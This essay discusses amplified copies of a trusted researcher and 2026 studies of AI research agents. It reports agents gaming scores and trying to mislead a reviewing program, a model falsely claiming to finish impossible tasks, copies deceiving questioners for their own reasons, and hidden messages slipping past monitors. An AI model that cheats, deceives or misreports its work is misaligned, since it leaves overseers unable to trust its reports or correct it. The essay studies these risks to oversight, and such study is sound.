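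Hannah's answers also serve purposes of her own. When a new student shows her a hopeless plan, she may call it interesting and suggest something smaller. If she thought a plan would help someone build a weapon, she might pretend to find it dull. A faithful copy will learn to withhold information or deceive people in the same situations.

Some critics of HCH argue that it is an agent, not a tool, because a person who receives a question can ignore it, answer one she thinks is more important, or mislead the questioner for a reason she considers good, and so can a tree of her copies. Choosing an honest person helps, but the tree has abilities she lacks. Someone who would never manipulate a colleague over an experiment might do so if she could foresee a disaster that nobody else believed in.

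Defenders can reply that the laboratory only needs an obedient research assistant that works on whatever question it gets. Critics answer that the reason to trust the copy was that it did what Hannah would do. If her colleagues want an assistant more obedient than she is, that reason no longer applies when the assistant acts differently from her.

They could ask Hannah to be blunt when she writes the training answers, and to write "I won't answer this" instead of something misleading if she doesn't want to help. This rule should remove the polite evasions. But none of the 1,700 plans gave her a powerful reason to break the rule, so her answers don't determine whether the copy would break the rule if it had such a reason.

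### How AI agents did research in 2026

The research agents in two prominent studies of 2026 were general language models, not copies of a trusted person. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

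Each benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a method's score on it is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. One that closes 90% on the first and nothing on the second gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving results on only one benchmark.

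The leading method for every fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

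Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see a score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky attempts. The check that the small models had kept their other abilities was loose. A model could lose around ten points on a test of following instructions and still pass, and on that test the models produced by the reported methods scored lower than the original models for all ten faults.

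A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result.

People made the most important judgements before the agents started, deciding which faults mattered, which benchmarks measured them and what counted as cheating. Within those limits, the agents were very good at finding methods that raised the score. A later version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better.

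Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions without a score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when the data in a table have changed in kind. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed it.

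The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with. But they gave up on them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals that might have detected a change, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

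Hannah's colleagues would expect her to notice that a test may have failed because it was too small to succeed. The agents missed this, even though a separate model pointed it out in its reviews of their drafts and never recommended acceptance. The model listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that rated their early drafts favorably. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

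A copy of Hannah might help here if it had learned which of ten objections she considers fatal. The study doesn't show that a model could learn this. It doesn't even show that the reviewing model could judge quality, because both papers were bad and a model that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, although it did find real data to work with. It spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan further tests with newer models. For now, the two studies suggest that agents can carry out research well, and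 can choose well among methods when a good measure exists, but are much worse at deciding whether their evidence answers the question.

### When reviewers cannot see the errors

For some questions, people's judgement isn't good enough to serve as the standard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even without precise criteria, but deciding what ten experiments imply about the safety of a new AI system is much harder.

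Science often recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If Hannah misses a leak, another team may fail to reproduce the result next year. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI can't rely on later correction, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

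Five reasons have been proposed for why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Copying a trusted researcher, Hannah, weakens one of them. A model trained on people's approval tends to keep the errors they don't notice, since training removes the others. The copy is trained to match Hannah's answers, so its training doesn't reward getting errors past her, though those answers still contain her own unnoticed errors. The other four reasons apply to the copy about as much as to other models. It may make mistakes that no person would make, it can write more reviews than anyone can read, and its reviews tend to share the same faults. After enough amplification, its arguments may also become too difficult for people to follow.

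Shared faults matter most when someone combines many results. Suppose a team thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then receives ten reassuring reports, each twice as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the reports are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth hardly more than one report, which would put the odds at only about 2 to 1. The agents in the Anthropic study tended to think alike. Of their methods for the fault of agreeing with users, 98% trained the model on its own answers in much the same way.

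Amplification still requires judgement to answer some of the smaller questions. For example, someone has to decide how much a particular experiment counts, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing schemes have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. Hannah faces this problem when she puts ten questions to the same copy, because all ten answers come from one source and their errors may be related.

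### Honesty over several rounds

Harth's third requirement was that distillation preserve honesty. Distillation may meet this requirement almost perfectly in each round and still fail it over many rounds. In an invented example, each new model claims in 1% of its replies to have checked a source it never opened, in addition to any false claims it learned from the previous round. Hannah notices 90% of the new false claims when she uses the model and keeps them out of the next training set, but she never notices the rest, so they stay in the training data.

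| After round | False claims Hannah can notice | False claims she can't notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

*Share of replies with a false claim of having checked something, with invented rates.*

Hannah counts the same number of false claims every time, so she has no sign that anything is getting worse. After twenty rounds, she misses more than two-thirds of the false claims. The total number of false claims might instead stay flat, if new training removed old ones as often as it added new ones. Nobody seems to have measured this over many rounds with a person in the loop. The 2018 experiment doesn't show which would happen, because its expert was a program that never claimed to have done anything.

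Honesty is a realistic worry, since current models make false claims about their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. A copy that starts from such a model might sometimes still make false claims, particularly on plans unlike those in Hannah's training answers.

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise has the same structure as Hannah's loop. Each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. If the agents also design the tests, a flaw in one test affects all the later research that relies on it. Amplified copies could likewise pass on a false belief about which checks matter, even if each copy honestly reports what it thinks.

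A program can easily catch some of a copy's false claims. If the copy has a search tool, for example, the program can compare the claim "I checked the source" with the record of the copy's searches. There is no such record for checking claims about the copy's reasoning, or for detecting a message it might hide in its choice of words.

For errors that a reader has to find, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. Hannah's colleagues could plant 50 false claims in the copy's replies and count how many she catches. If she catches 45, she probably notices about 90% of similar errors, but the copy's own errors may be subtler than the planted ones. Her colleagues could also ask Hannah and the copy to judge finished projects from their original plans, choosing projects whose outcomes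 are known but too recent for the model to have read about.

Hannah's colleagues should compare every new model with Hannah working alone. If they compare each model only with the one before it, a change of 0.1 percentage points per round will look like chance every time. They could keep 100 plans that no model trains on, investigate each thoroughly enough to know which claims are true, and test every new model on them. A shift from 1% to 3% would still be hard to detect in 100 replies, so each model should answer every plan many times. Someone other than Hannah should also check the claims she tends to accept.
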